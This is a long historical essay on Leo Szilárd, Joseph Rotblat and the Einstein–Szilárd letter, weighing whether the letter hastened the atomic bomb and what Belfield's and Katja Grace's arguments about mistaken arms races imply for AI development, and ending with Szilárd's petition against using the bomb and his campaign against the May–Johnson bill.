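People can join a race by mistake, as Belfield describes, and they can also carry on after the reason for racing has gone. One of Belfield's readers drew this second lesson from Rotblat's essay, and Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. He compared two biological weapons programmes. President Nixon closed the American one in 1969, but the Soviet one kept growing because by then many officials, officers and scientists had a stake in its survival.

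How harshly to judge Rotblat's colleagues depends on what they knew. Anyone at Los Alamos could see in late 1944 that Germany was losing. But Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick gave him intelligence that others did not get, and Sherwin replied that the Alsos findings reached Los Alamos only much later. A scientist who stayed that winter may have sincerely feared a German shortcut to the bomb, as Rotblat had until Chadwick's visit. Nobody could still fear this after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the work continued for the three months until Hiroshima. Szilárd also stayed on the project, and he responded to the end of the German threat by petitioning against using the bomb on Japan.

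The resignation also shows a weakness in Belfield's advice about leaving. A scientist who wants to slow a project by leaving it has to be able to tell people why. Rotblat sacrificed a good deal by resigning, but it had no visible effect on the project, partly because his colleagues did not learn why he left. Belfield knows this, which is why he is so wary of secrecy.

Rotblat claimed no special virtue. He told Sherwin that he felt more responsible than colleagues who had been recruited, because he had started the work in Liverpool on his own initiative. He had also decided beforehand what the bomb was for, so he could recognise when that purpose disappeared. Even so, he wrote forty years later that in a similar war "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

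### The debate under the essay

Belfield's readers challenged him most on hindsight. One, whom he addressed as Christian (probably his later co-author Christian Ruhl), asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. A murderous regime might then have had the world's only nuclear weapons. This reader argued that when nobody can be sure about an enemy, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and that one should compare how bad the possible outcomes would be.

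Suppose, for illustration, that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been twenty times as harmful as the arrival of nuclear weapons some years early. An American sprint would then have been justified if it lowered the chance of that monopoly by more than five percentage points. In 1939 a reasonable person could easily have thought that it would. Rabi's reply to Fermi about the ten per cent follows the same logic. By the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, so the reasoning that supports the letter no longer justified the project as a response to Germany.

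Belfield largely accepted the objection. He had already written in the essay that the scientists were "arguably right" to act on what they knew, and he said that actions between 1939 and 1942 were defensible. He was interested in how valuable accurate information would have been in 1942, and how little it changed when it finally came. Another reader asked whether he should then call the letter a tragedy at all, since the tragic part was continuing after Germany had given up. That reader seems right, because once Belfield concedes that it was reasonable to sound the alarm, he mostly objects to what happened after 1942, and Szilárd had far less control over that than Groves did.

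The concession is also in tension with Belfield's advice that people should be "highly confident" of a rival sprint before they support one of their own. Szilárd could not have had such confidence in August 1939, because Germany was not sprinting. Belfield could reply that AI calls for a stricter test because hasty work on AGI might itself cause a catastrophe, a danger the atomic scientists did not face to the same degree. That reply is reasonable, but it bases the stricter test on a view about AI rather than on Szilárd's mistake.

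Another reader suggested that the United States and Germany really were racing until 1942, so the lesson should be to keep checking whether the race is still on. Belfield answered that funding is what counts, and that Roosevelt approved serious money only in October 1941, so any earlier race was not intense. The reader replied, "I suppose sprints start out as jogs." The reader's version is more accurate and more useful. Both countries had uranium projects in 1939. Someone checking that year would have found a real German programme and could not have predicted that it would stay small, so only a later check would have revealed the mistake.

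A reader named Stefan objected to Belfield's choice of cases, because he thought that a writer who wants a general lesson should survey all of the cases. Belfield tells two stories in which people overestimated a rival, and he adds other examples. In the mid-1950s the United States built more than 2,500 bombers to match a Soviet long-range fleet that it believed numbered in the hundreds, but the Soviets had only about 30 such bombers in 1956. In the 1970s the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme because it believed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, though the Americans had already destroyed theirs. Belfield mentions only in passing that people also underestimate their rivals. For example, American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade, but it took four years.

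Belfield agreed that his essay could not establish a pattern. He had relied mainly on two books and picked cases by their outcome, much as other writers pick Rutherford and Fermi to illustrate expert error. He wanted to give AI researchers a memorable story that might lead them to check whether they are in a race before they speed up, and he hoped that someone would study how common such mistakes are. The essay succeeds on those terms, because it shows that clever, decent people can misjudge a race. It gives no reason to think that the next claim of a race is more likely to be false than true.

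### What Einstein and Szilárd regretted

Belfield writes that Einstein and Ellsberg each described their part as the greatest mistake of their lives. Einstein said something close to this to the chemist Linus Pauling, who noted after a visit in 1954 that Einstein called signing the letter to Roosevelt his one great mistake, but added that the danger of a German bomb was some justification. People who quote Einstein's regret often leave out this justification, which Belfield also concedes.

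There is less evidence for the claim about Szilárd. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, Belfield and Ruhl write that Szilárd, like Einstein, called his involvement the greatest mistake of his life, but they quote no statement of his to that effect. His remark about "a black day in the history of mankind" expresses dread, but he made it in December 1942 and then worked on the project for the rest of the war. He clearly came to oppose what the government did with the bomb, which is different from wishing he had never raised the alarm.

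### Where the argument went next

The Bulletin article is written for policy makers and covers space weapons, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles as well as AI. It borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a military build-up that doesn't suit a country's real situation. It drops Heisenberg's worry about the atmosphere. It also changes the essay's judgement that the atomic scientists were "arguably right" to lead the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew, to "surely right". This moves most of the blame from the scientists to the intelligence services, which could have found out more.

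Belfield and Ruhl also explain why AI may be especially prone to false alarms. Software is harder for inspectors to verify than missiles, which they can count. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country could fairly easily fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to copy it. One reader of the article suggested that even a real German programme did not require an American bomb. The Allies could have tried to win the war before Germany finished, or to sabotage its work, as they did with some success to its heavy water supply in Norway.

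The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced that the article had won the Bulletin's Leonard M. Rieser award for 2022. People on the forums have kept returning to the original essay, linking to it in 2024 in a post accusing "China hawks" of manufacturing an AI arms race, in a discussion of the commission's Manhattan Project proposal, and in a tribute to Rotblat on his birthday.

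Katja Grace, who wrote MIRI's study of Szilárd, also wrote the best-known post that links to the essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022). Her case against racing is different from Belfield's. He questions whether the rival is really racing, while she considers whether racing would be worthwhile even if it is.

She starts with a simple game between two players. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does. She next supposes that building might destroy everything, at a cost of ten units to each player. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, a player can expect the following:

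| | The other player builds | The other player does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −6 | −1 |
| Does not build | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to copy the other player. Grace's numbers imply two thresholds, which she does not work out. If p is the chance of destruction, building alone has an expected value of 9 − 20p, which beats doing nothing only when p is below 45 per cent. Against a player who builds, building has an expected value of −1 − 10p, which beats −10 whenever p is below 90 per cent. So a player should always build when p is below 45 per cent, never build when it is above 90 per cent, and in between build only if the other does.

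Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, so the percentages aren't estimates for real AI. But the game shows that Belfield's advice matters most in the middle range, where the best choice depends on whether the rival is building and a false report of a race can cause a real one. Rotblat's choice also depended on his rival, since he wanted a bomb only if Hitler might have one.

Grace's article gives Szilárd a different role. She suggests that journals could confirm a dangerous result and record who found it first without printing the details, and she credits him and his colleagues with such a scheme. She was unsure whether they also paid scientists for their silence, but the fund Szilárd proposed came to nothing.

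Grace returned to the subject in April 2026 with *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She conceded that her point is hard to get across because people at AI companies say they are racing and act as if they are. She still held that going fast is not clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds.

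## Did the 1939 letter bring the bomb forward?

Belfield's judgement that the Einstein–Szilárd letter was a tragedy makes sense only if the letter brought the bomb forward. Einstein signed it in August 1939, and the Army became involved in 1942. For more than two of the years between, the US government spent very little on uranium. The letter's importance depends largely on what ended that slow period.

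### What Einstein and Szilárd asked for

The letter began as an attempt to keep uranium ore from Germany. Early in July 1939 Szilárd calculated that a reactor of graphite and uranium looked very promising, and he and Wigner began to worry that the Germans would buy ore from the Belgian Congo. Einstein knew the Belgian queen, so they drove to Long Island to ask him to write to her. Szilárd recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) that they had almost given up looking for Einstein's cabin when a boy of seven or eight showed them the way. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction but grasped it at once. He preferred to write to a Belgian minister he knew, and Wigner wanted to give the State Department two weeks to object.

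Szilárd felt uneasy about this plan and asked for advice. A fellow refugee sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's administration. Sachs told him that government departments would be no use and offered to deliver a letter to the president in person. Szilárd drafted a long version and a short one because he did not know how much a president would read about uranium. Einstein signed the long one.

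*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) covers barely two typed pages. In it, Einstein called a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium almost certain in the immediate future. He thought a bomb was "conceivable – though much less certain". A bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to stay in touch with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments by finding private donors and industrial laboratories willing to help.

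Szilárd recalled that he and Einstein wanted the government's blessing so that they could raise money from foundations. They did not ask for a government grant, a programme to build a bomb, or the factories that later took most of the Manhattan Project's money.

### Two years of small sums

The US government had heard about uranium before the letter. The physicist Henry Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account released in August 1945, that Pegram telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged for Fermi to speak there. The Navy asked the physicists to keep it informed and did nothing more.

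Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October 1939, ten weeks after Einstein signed the letter. By then war had broken out in Europe. According to Stefano Ruzza's *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, Szilárd and Einstein had also tried to recruit the aviator Charles Lindbergh as a second courier, until he gave a speech in September against American involvement in the war. After the meeting, Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which consisted of Briggs and one officer each from the Army and the Navy.

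The committee first met on 21 October, with Szilárd, Wigner and Teller present. Szilárd had not planned to mention money, but Teller passed on a colleague's opinion of how much the research could use, and the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked what they needed. Szilárd said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with a few more experiments. Adamson told them that it usually takes two wars to prove a new weapon and that morale wins wars anyway. Wigner replied that if so, perhaps someone should cut the Army's budget. Adamson then promised the $2,000.

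On 1 November the committee reported that uranium might provide bombs "with a destructiveness vastly greater than anything now known", and recommended a thorough investigation. Roosevelt's aide replied that the president "wished to keep it on file" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Early Government Support*, 2014), and the report stayed there for months.

Szilárd later found it incredible that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Fermi worked on cosmic rays while he and Szilárd waited for graphite. The appeal to Washington may have encouraged them to wait, though they had few other sources of help. Just before the committee met, Szilárd had asked Union Carbon and Carbide to lend him $2,000 worth of graphite, but the company would only sell it.

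Szilárd's threat to publish in 1940 may also have achieved less than his admirers think. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* credits it with freeing the promised $6,000. But Smyth cites a memorandum of 20 February in which Briggs reported that the Army and Navy had transferred the money, and Einstein wrote the letter mentioning Szilárd's paper later, on 7 March. The threat probably did more to bring about the committee's second meeting, in April.

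In June 1940, as France was falling, Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush and put the uranium committee under it. This gave uranium research a more powerful sponsor but shut Szilárd out of the committee's deliberations. He recalled that Briggs convened a technical subcommittee that included him, Fermi and Wigner, and announced that it would dissolve at the end of the meeting. Briggs explained that if the government spent half a million dollars on uranium and failed, Congress might ask why it had taken the advice of foreigners and recent citizens. By Szilárd's account, this stopped the work for another six months.

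Columbia received a contract for $40,000 in November 1940. A year later Bush's organisation had approved sixteen uranium projects, worth about $300,000 in all. Smyth compares this with the several million dollars the organisation had approved for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### The report from Britain

American officials hesitated partly because they expected a bomb to be enormous. According to the museum, Teller's early calculations suggested a critical mass of as much as 30 tons of uranium. In Britain, the MAUD committee considered a bomb made only of uranium-235. Its chairman, the physicist George Thomson, had decided to warn his government after reading the French paper of April 1939. The MAUD report of July 1941 estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, which an aircraft could easily carry, and concluded that one could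 be ready before the war ended.

The report did not get prompt attention in Washington. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, writes that the British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood it. Wellerstein told Grace that Briggs had received the report and not shared it, and that Oliphant spent his visit persuading senior American scientists, above all Bush. Smyth treats Oliphant's visit as one of many conversations. He writes that Bush and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw a draft informally during the summer, and that Thomson gave Conant the official report on 3 October. Smyth was writing an official history while most of these men still held office, so he had reason to be tactful about Briggs. In both versions, the British findings reached Bush by early autumn.

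Bush was also under pressure at home. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes how Ernest Lawrence complained to him about the slow pace of the work. In the spring of 1941 Bush had asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review, which the physicist Arthur Compton led.

On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British conclusions to Roosevelt without waiting for Compton's final report. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, and to discuss construction with the Army, but to come back before starting production. Compton reported on 6 November that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million. Roosevelt returned this report on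 19 January 1942 with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that Bush keep it in his own safe. By then Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States was at war.

The sums in these accounts show how abruptly the work changed:

| Date | Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | First transfer from the Army and Navy | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | Contract with Columbia | $40,000 |
| By November 1941 | All sixteen approved projects | about $300,000 |
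| December 1941 | One grant to Lawrence | $400,000 |
| 1942 | Proposed budget for 1943, Army and civilian shares together | about $84 million |
| Late 1942 | Bush's estimate for producing bombs | $400 million |
| By the end | Actual cost | $2 billion |

The grant to Lawrence was larger than the total Bush's organisation had approved up to the month before. All the projects the organisation had approved by November 1941 came to less than one six-thousandth of the bomb's final cost.

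### Wellerstein's counterfactual

Wellerstein thinks the United States would have had the bomb at about the same time without the letter. First, some other part of the government would probably have set up a similar committee. Sachs already knew about fission, the Naval Research Laboratory was looking into it, and Bush would have needed a uranium committee by 1940 in any case. Second, the committee was not a necessary step. By early 1941 it had convinced the administrators only that a bomb was possible in theory and unlikely to arrive soon. Wellerstein thinks if matters had stayed there, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945. The push to build one came from Britain, and it would have come without the letter. "I doubt it would have affected anything much at all", he told Grace, whose own study reached a similar conclusion.

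The claim about a substitute committee is the weaker of the two. The Navy had a chance to fund uranium research in March 1939 and again that July, when Szilárd asked its adviser Ross Gunn for money. Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such work. But by the autumn of 1940 it was paying the chemist Harold Urey to work on separating uranium with centrifuges, so another committee would probably have appeared, though perhaps a year later.

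The argument that the committee was unnecessary is much stronger, because it rests on undisputed dates and sums. But Smyth notes that Compton's reviewers did not see the British report, and he therefore treats the two as independent evaluations. The reviewers had grown more hopeful partly because of new measurements of how readily uranium-235 splits. If American research was reaching the same answer on its own, the committee deserves more credit than Wellerstein gives it, since it had sponsored some of that research.

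The two evaluations were not wholly independent, though. Bush and Conant asked for Compton's third report partly because they had learned that the British were optimistic, and Compton and Lawrence discussed the matter with Conant that September, soon after Oliphant's visit. Bush also went to Roosevelt four weeks before Compton reported. Without the British, the Americans might have decided to build a bomb some months later, and it is hard to tell whether the delay would have stretched to years.

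Wellerstein admits that his counterfactual is speculative. He also allows that the committee may have helped in another way, by drawing in scientists who would otherwise have been busy with other war work. Radar, for example, had more money and a clearer purpose in 1940.

### The case for the letter

The best argument for the letter's importance is that the first $6,000 paid for the graphite used in Fermi and Anderson's 1940 measurement. Sachs cited the encouraging result that May when he pressed the White House for more support. The measurement led to the Columbia contract, and the Columbia work led to the Chicago reactor of December 1942. Much larger reactors of this general kind made the plutonium for the bomb the United States tested in July 1945 and for the one it dropped on Nagasaki.

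The Hiroshima bomb did not need a reactor. It used uranium-235, which factories separated from natural uranium, and it was the kind of bomb the MAUD report had described. If the letter saved time, it probably did so for the plutonium bomb, which needed a reactor.

Szilárd himself contributed considerably to the reactor. In the summer of 1939 he turned to graphite while Fermi was still trying to make a reactor work with ordinary water. Five days after the committee's first meeting he sent Briggs a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (1939), proposing to embed 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide in about 100 tons of graphite. He admitted that nobody could predict whether this would work. By June 1940, Smyth writes, nearly all American research on the chain reaction was at Columbia, with Fermi and Szilárd in immediate charge. The National Museum of Nuclear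 Science & History attributes the reactor's success partly to Szilárd's lattice arrangement of the uranium and his work with suppliers to remove boron from the graphite.

These achievements belong to Szilárd rather than to the letter. He needed money for graphite, but not necessarily from the government. An inventor friend had lent him $2,000 for his neutron experiment in March 1939, and that year he founded an association to raise private funds for chain-reaction research. Union Carbon and Carbide's refusal shows that private money was hard to find, so the government's $6,000 probably saved him some time.

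Some historians rate the letter more highly than Wellerstein does. Michael Stoff, writing for the history website Not Even Past, calls it a tipping point and a "master plan" for the Manhattan Project. The letter did foreshadow the cooperation of government, science and industry, but "master plan" is too strong for a letter that proposed an unofficial go-between and some private donations. The Department of Energy's history more carefully describes Roosevelt's approval of uranium research in October 1939 as "merely the first decision among many".

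Ruzza also starts from the letter, but he doubts that history would have changed much if Einstein had refused to sign it or Sachs had failed to deliver it. He thinks Szilárd was determined enough to find another signatory, perhaps Fermi, and another route to the president. Unlike Wellerstein's counterfactual, this one leaves Szilárd free to write another letter, so it shifts importance from the letter to Szilárd. Even without Szilárd, there would still have been Wigner, who had insisted in March 1939 that the physicists inform the government.

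The people involved thought the letter had brought the government in. In March 1945 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that the president had "started the Government's activity in this field" by appointing Briggs's committee, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). Szilárd had drafted this letter too, to get himself a hearing, so it was bound to stress his importance. A year earlier, in notes for a talk with Bush, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (1944), Szilárd had also dated government sponsorship from October 1939, but complained that administrators had "crippled" the scientists' work from the start. He had grievances against them, but the small sums and long gaps fit his complaint quite well.

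Wellerstein suggests that the government helped make the letter famous. Officials slipped it into many early copies of Smyth's report. Einstein was a well-known pacifist and the most admired scientist in the world, so if he had thought the bomb necessary, few people would feel able to object. Readers of Smyth's chapter on the early years would have learned how little money followed the letter.

### Three claims about causes

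AI risk writers often merge three claims: that the letter started the Manhattan Project, that scientists collectively made the project possible, and that Szilárd in particular caused the bomb to be built sooner.

The letter started the government's sponsorship of uranium research, but not the programme to build a bomb. That programme grew out of decisions in 1941 and 1942. By then, Bush had taken control of the work from Briggs and was relying on new evidence about uranium-235.

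The claim about scientists in general has the best support. Smyth attributes Bush's decision to the British and American reports, the findings of two physical scientists the Americans had sent to England, and urging from a number of physicists. Roosevelt could hardly have judged the physics for himself. Belfield's argument depends only on this broader claim, so it can hold despite Wellerstein's objection. But in that case, the people who did most to speed up the American programme were Thomson's committee, Oliphant, Lawrence, Compton and Bush. They acted two years after the letter, with much better evidence that a bomb would work.

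Szilárd himself probably brought the bomb forward a little, mainly through his work on the reactor, though nobody has shown by how much. A few months seems plausible for the plutonium bomb. Belfield suggests that the whole scientific effort brought the bomb forward by a decade, which is far more than anyone could attribute to the letter.

The British work stemmed partly from the French paper on neutrons, which Szilárd had tried to keep out of print. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to delay publication, Thomson might have warned his government later, and the report that persuaded Bush might also have arrived later. The paper's publication may therefore have done more to hasten the American bomb than the letter to Roosevelt did.

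The letter had little effect on when the bomb was built, which makes it a weaker example of both success and disaster. A writer who plays down its influence on the arms race cannot consistently give it full credit for protecting the Allies.

Even a small effect could still have mattered in the war with Japan. Suppose, for illustration, that the letter and the early graphite work brought the plutonium bomb forward by six months. Without them, the first test would have come in January 1946, after the American invasion of Japan planned for November 1945. The Hiroshima bomb might still have been ready in August, since it did not depend on a reactor, but there would have been no plutonium bomb to drop on Nagasaki three days later.

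## The view that his protest and arms-control work are the part to follow

In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, Szilárd began to ask what the bomb was now for. He spent four months trying to keep the United States from dropping it on Japanese cities, and then nineteen years trying to limit the weapons that followed. Admirers of this work tend to praise his effort more than its results. Zia Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, quotes the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov on Szilárd's "innate, acute feeling of personal responsibility for the fate of mankind", as well as Szilárd's own maxim that "it is not necessary to succeed in order to persevere". Perseverance is a fair standard for judging his character, but anyone who wants to copy his methods also needs to know which ones worked.

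### The memorandum and the meeting with Byrnes

In a memorandum of September 1942, quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard* (2015), Szilárd feared that the Allies might win the war but "lose the peace that will follow". In March 1945 he set out the danger for Roosevelt. He estimated that a country starting from scratch could, within six years and for about $500 million, build bombs equal to ten million tons of TNT. A single one might destroy ten square miles, and thirty million Americans lived in cities of more than 250,000 people. He asked whether the United States should delay using the bomb until it was in a better position to negotiate controls with the Soviet Union. But he also asked whether spending two years building an overwhelming lead would make the Soviets more cooperative, so he had not yet ruled out an arms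 race.

Because of secrecy, Szilárd could tell almost nobody. He saw no point in talking to Groves or Bush, and he could not approach anyone between them and the president. Einstein wrote him an introduction, and Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, surprised him by saying he hoped the president would read the memorandum. Less than five minutes after Szilárd returned to his office, Compton's assistant came in and told him that Roosevelt had died.

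Szilárd knew many people who could reach Roosevelt, but nobody who could reach Harry Truman. He reasoned that the Manhattan Project was so large that it must employ someone from Kansas City, where Truman had political ties. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary sent him on to James Byrnes, a former official living in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilárd did not know that Byrnes would soon be Secretary of State. Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up that month to consider how to use the bomb.

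In Szilárd's later account of the conversation, Byrnes said Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilárd answered that the Soviets could get rich ore from Czechoslovakia, and that nobody could responsibly rule out poorer ore in a country as vast as Russia. He thought the government should not even test the bomb until it had decided what to do after the war. Byrnes replied that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. He also thought that displaying American power might make the Soviets easier to manage in Eastern Europe, and remarked that Szilárd, as a Hungarian, would not want them to stay in Hungary. Szilárd feared an arms race that might destroy both the United States and the Soviet Union, and the remark offended his "sense of proportion".

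Szilárd later conceded that he had been wrong in one of these arguments, and agreed that keeping the bomb secret would have been useless because governments form a policy only under pressure. He had told Bush something similar in January 1944, so he was arguing against his own earlier view when he asked Byrnes to put off the test.

### The Franck Report

The visit enraged the Army. Walter Bartky, the laboratory's associate director, had gone with Szilárd, and Groves summoned him and told him that Szilárd had breached security by handing Byrnes a secret document. Compton calmed things down by appointing an official committee under the physicist James Franck to discuss whether and how to use the bomb. Szilárd joined it.

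The Franck Report, which the committee finished on 11 June, proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, "on the desert or a barren island". If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb only with the approval of the United Nations and of public opinion at home. Mian stresses how radical this was, since it would have taken the decision away from the president and his generals.

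Scientists helped to defeat the proposal, so the episode is a poor example of scientists united against politicians. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), the Interim Committee's four scientific advisers wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The four were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who had appointed Franck's committee. CERN Courier attributes Compton's position to his political philosophy, which was much closer to the government's nationalist aims than to Franck's.

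Szilárd had already tried to persuade Oppenheimer in Washington. Oppenheimer thought the bomb had no military significance, but believed the Soviets would understand its use on Japan if the Americans told them beforehand. Szilárd replied that they would "understand it only too well."

### Two versions of the petition

Early that summer the Army stopped the Chicago laboratory from telephoning Los Alamos, and Szilárd guessed that the test was near. He no longer expected to change the government's mind, but he wanted scientists to put their moral objections on record, because Franck's committee had argued mainly from expediency.

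His original text was less absolute than the museum's description of it as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs. In the version of 3 July, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), the 59 signers in Chicago opposed using the bomb "in the present phase of the war", at least unless the United States first published its terms and gave Japan a chance to surrender. If Japan then refused, they thought the United States might have to re-examine its position. The harshest passage compared American air raids on Japanese cities with the German raids on England that Americans had condemned.

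Hardly any of the petition's signers were chemists, so Szilárd went to ask the chemists why. They told him that all that mattered was whether dropping the bomb or fighting on without it would kill fewer people. He dismissed this as a utilitarian argument he knew from Germany. The argument deserved a better answer, because continuing the war would also have killed a great many civilians, and his own petition called for a speedy end to the war.

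Some colleagues said they would sign something milder. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the test. It leaves out the comparison with German bombing and accepts that the United States might have to use the bomb in certain circumstances. The signers asked Truman not to use it unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and still refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. They also warned that a country that broke its obligation of restraint would find it harder to bring the weapon under control.

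Seventy people signed, including Wigner and Bartky. Nearly twenty had chemists' job titles, so the softer wording seems to have won over some chemists. But the total was only eleven higher than for the stronger version, so if Szilárd remembered the first list correctly, several people who had signed that version did not sign the weaker one.

The first request is more modest than the petition's reputation suggests. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. A defender of the bombing could say this met the petition's condition. The signers could answer that the terms were not detailed, because they did not mention the emperor's future, which mattered greatly to the Japanese government.

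Szilárd also sent the first version of his petition to other sites. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he pointed out that people widely condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' acts. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, many people signed before the Army stopped the petition, saying it implied that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, the most popular option was instead a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

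### Who kept it from Truman

Belfield blames Byrnes for the petition's failure to reach Truman, but accounts of the petition point to Groves and the War Department. Byrnes did refuse to pass on the spring memorandum, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Szilárd wanted to send the petition straight to the White House. Franck and others said they would sign only if it went through official channels, and Szilárd agreed, which he later regretted. Franck's name is not among the seventy signers. Szilárd gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols on 24 July with a request for speed, and Nichols delivered it to Groves the next day. Groves kept it until 1 August, when a messenger took it to Stimson's office. Truman was still crossing the Atlantic when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. The Interim Committee's secretary wrote in 1946 that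 sending the petition on would have served "no useful purpose", because the authorities had already settled the question and the president was abroad.

While Szilárd's petition circulated, Groves was looking for evidence against him. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) reproduces the letter in which Groves asked Lindemann what Szilárd had told him in Washington in 1943. A leak might have allowed a charge under the Espionage Act. Lindemann replied that Szilárd's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". He said Szilárd had refused to discuss even a point from their work at Oxford, because he was by then working for the American government.

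Faster delivery would probably have made no difference, since Szilárd himself thought the decision was beyond reach. But the Army also frustrated his more limited aim of putting the scientists' opposition on record. After Hiroshima an officer in Chicago raised no objection to releasing the petition, but later in August Groves had it made secret again. An intelligence officer explained that readers might infer dissension in the project that could have slowed the work. The editors of Szilárd's reminiscences date the petition's final release to July 1957, while *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* gives 1961. On either date, it came at least a decade too late to affect the first debates about the bomb.

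Some signers may have suffered for signing. Dannen's notes to the petition describe official lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they left the project. He thinks officials probably used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it. The museum reports that few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, but others objected to the work.

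### The May–Johnson bill

Szilárd had much more success that autumn. The War Department had written the May–Johnson bill, which many scientists feared would leave atomic energy under military control. The House Military Affairs Committee heard only the bill's supporters, for a single day, and then closed the hearing. Officials had asked the scientists not to speak publicly about the bomb, and had let them think that talking might upset international negotiations. Compton now told them that the War Department had really wanted to avoid unnecessary discussion in Congress. Szilárd stood up and said that no such bill would pass without discussion if he could help it.

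Szilárd gave the story to two Chicago newspapers, and one printed it on the front page. He then went to Washington with the physicist Edward Condon, where a trade union's legislative adviser introduced them to a friendly member of the committee. Under public pressure, the committee's chairman reopened the hearing for one more day. Szilárd wrote his testimony overnight, and his testimony and the questions took two and a half hours. The bill's opponents then kept it in the Rules Committee, so it never reached the floor of the House. In 1946 Congress passed a different law, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

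His opposition to the bill is the best evidence that he changed an outcome, though he had a good deal of help. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge organised against it. The bill also had weak support inside the government. The Navy had no particular view of it, and James Newman, whose office was supposed to steer it through Congress, told Szilárd that he disliked it too. Szilárd later thought he could have gone home when the Senate began its own hearings, because more influential people had taken up the cause.

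The law changed who managed American atomic energy, but the United States went on building bombs. It had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons by the late 1960s, according to Mian. Szilárd and his younger colleagues also failed to convince officials that the Soviet Union would need no more than five years to make a bomb. Bush, Conant and Compton all said it would take perhaps fifteen years, but the Soviets took four.

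The petition and the bill show what the scientists lost when the government took over the project. In 1940 Szilárd could still threaten to publish a paper, but by August 1945 he could not release even a petition that contained no technical secrets. A few officials made the decision about Japan in private, and the Army controlled access to the president. Three months later, the bill had to go through Congress, newspapers could report on it, and government departments disagreed about it. Szilárd had much the same allies in both campaigns but did better when Congress had to decide, which gives later scientists a reason to push for such decisions to be made in public.

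### Private diplomacy

International control of the bomb was a far larger aim. Soon after Hiroshima, Szilárd persuaded the University of Chicago to call a meeting of influential Americans. One of them, Joseph Weiner, predicted that there would be no preventive war and no agreement on inspection. He expected that the Soviets would eventually get the bomb and a new balance would form. Szilárd later admitted that Weiner had shown more foresight than anyone else there.

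Szilárd kept proposing schemes anyway. In 1946 he suggested that Einstein join him in forming the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money to educate the public. In 1947 he wrote an open letter to Stalin proposing that American and Soviet leaders broadcast to each other's citizens. He also proposed that a group of scholars call for the Secretary of State's resignation, and that Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson, rivals for the presidency, run together in 1956. None of the proposals he made to governments or politicians in these years had much effect. Bernstein thinks Szilárd misunderstood American politics.

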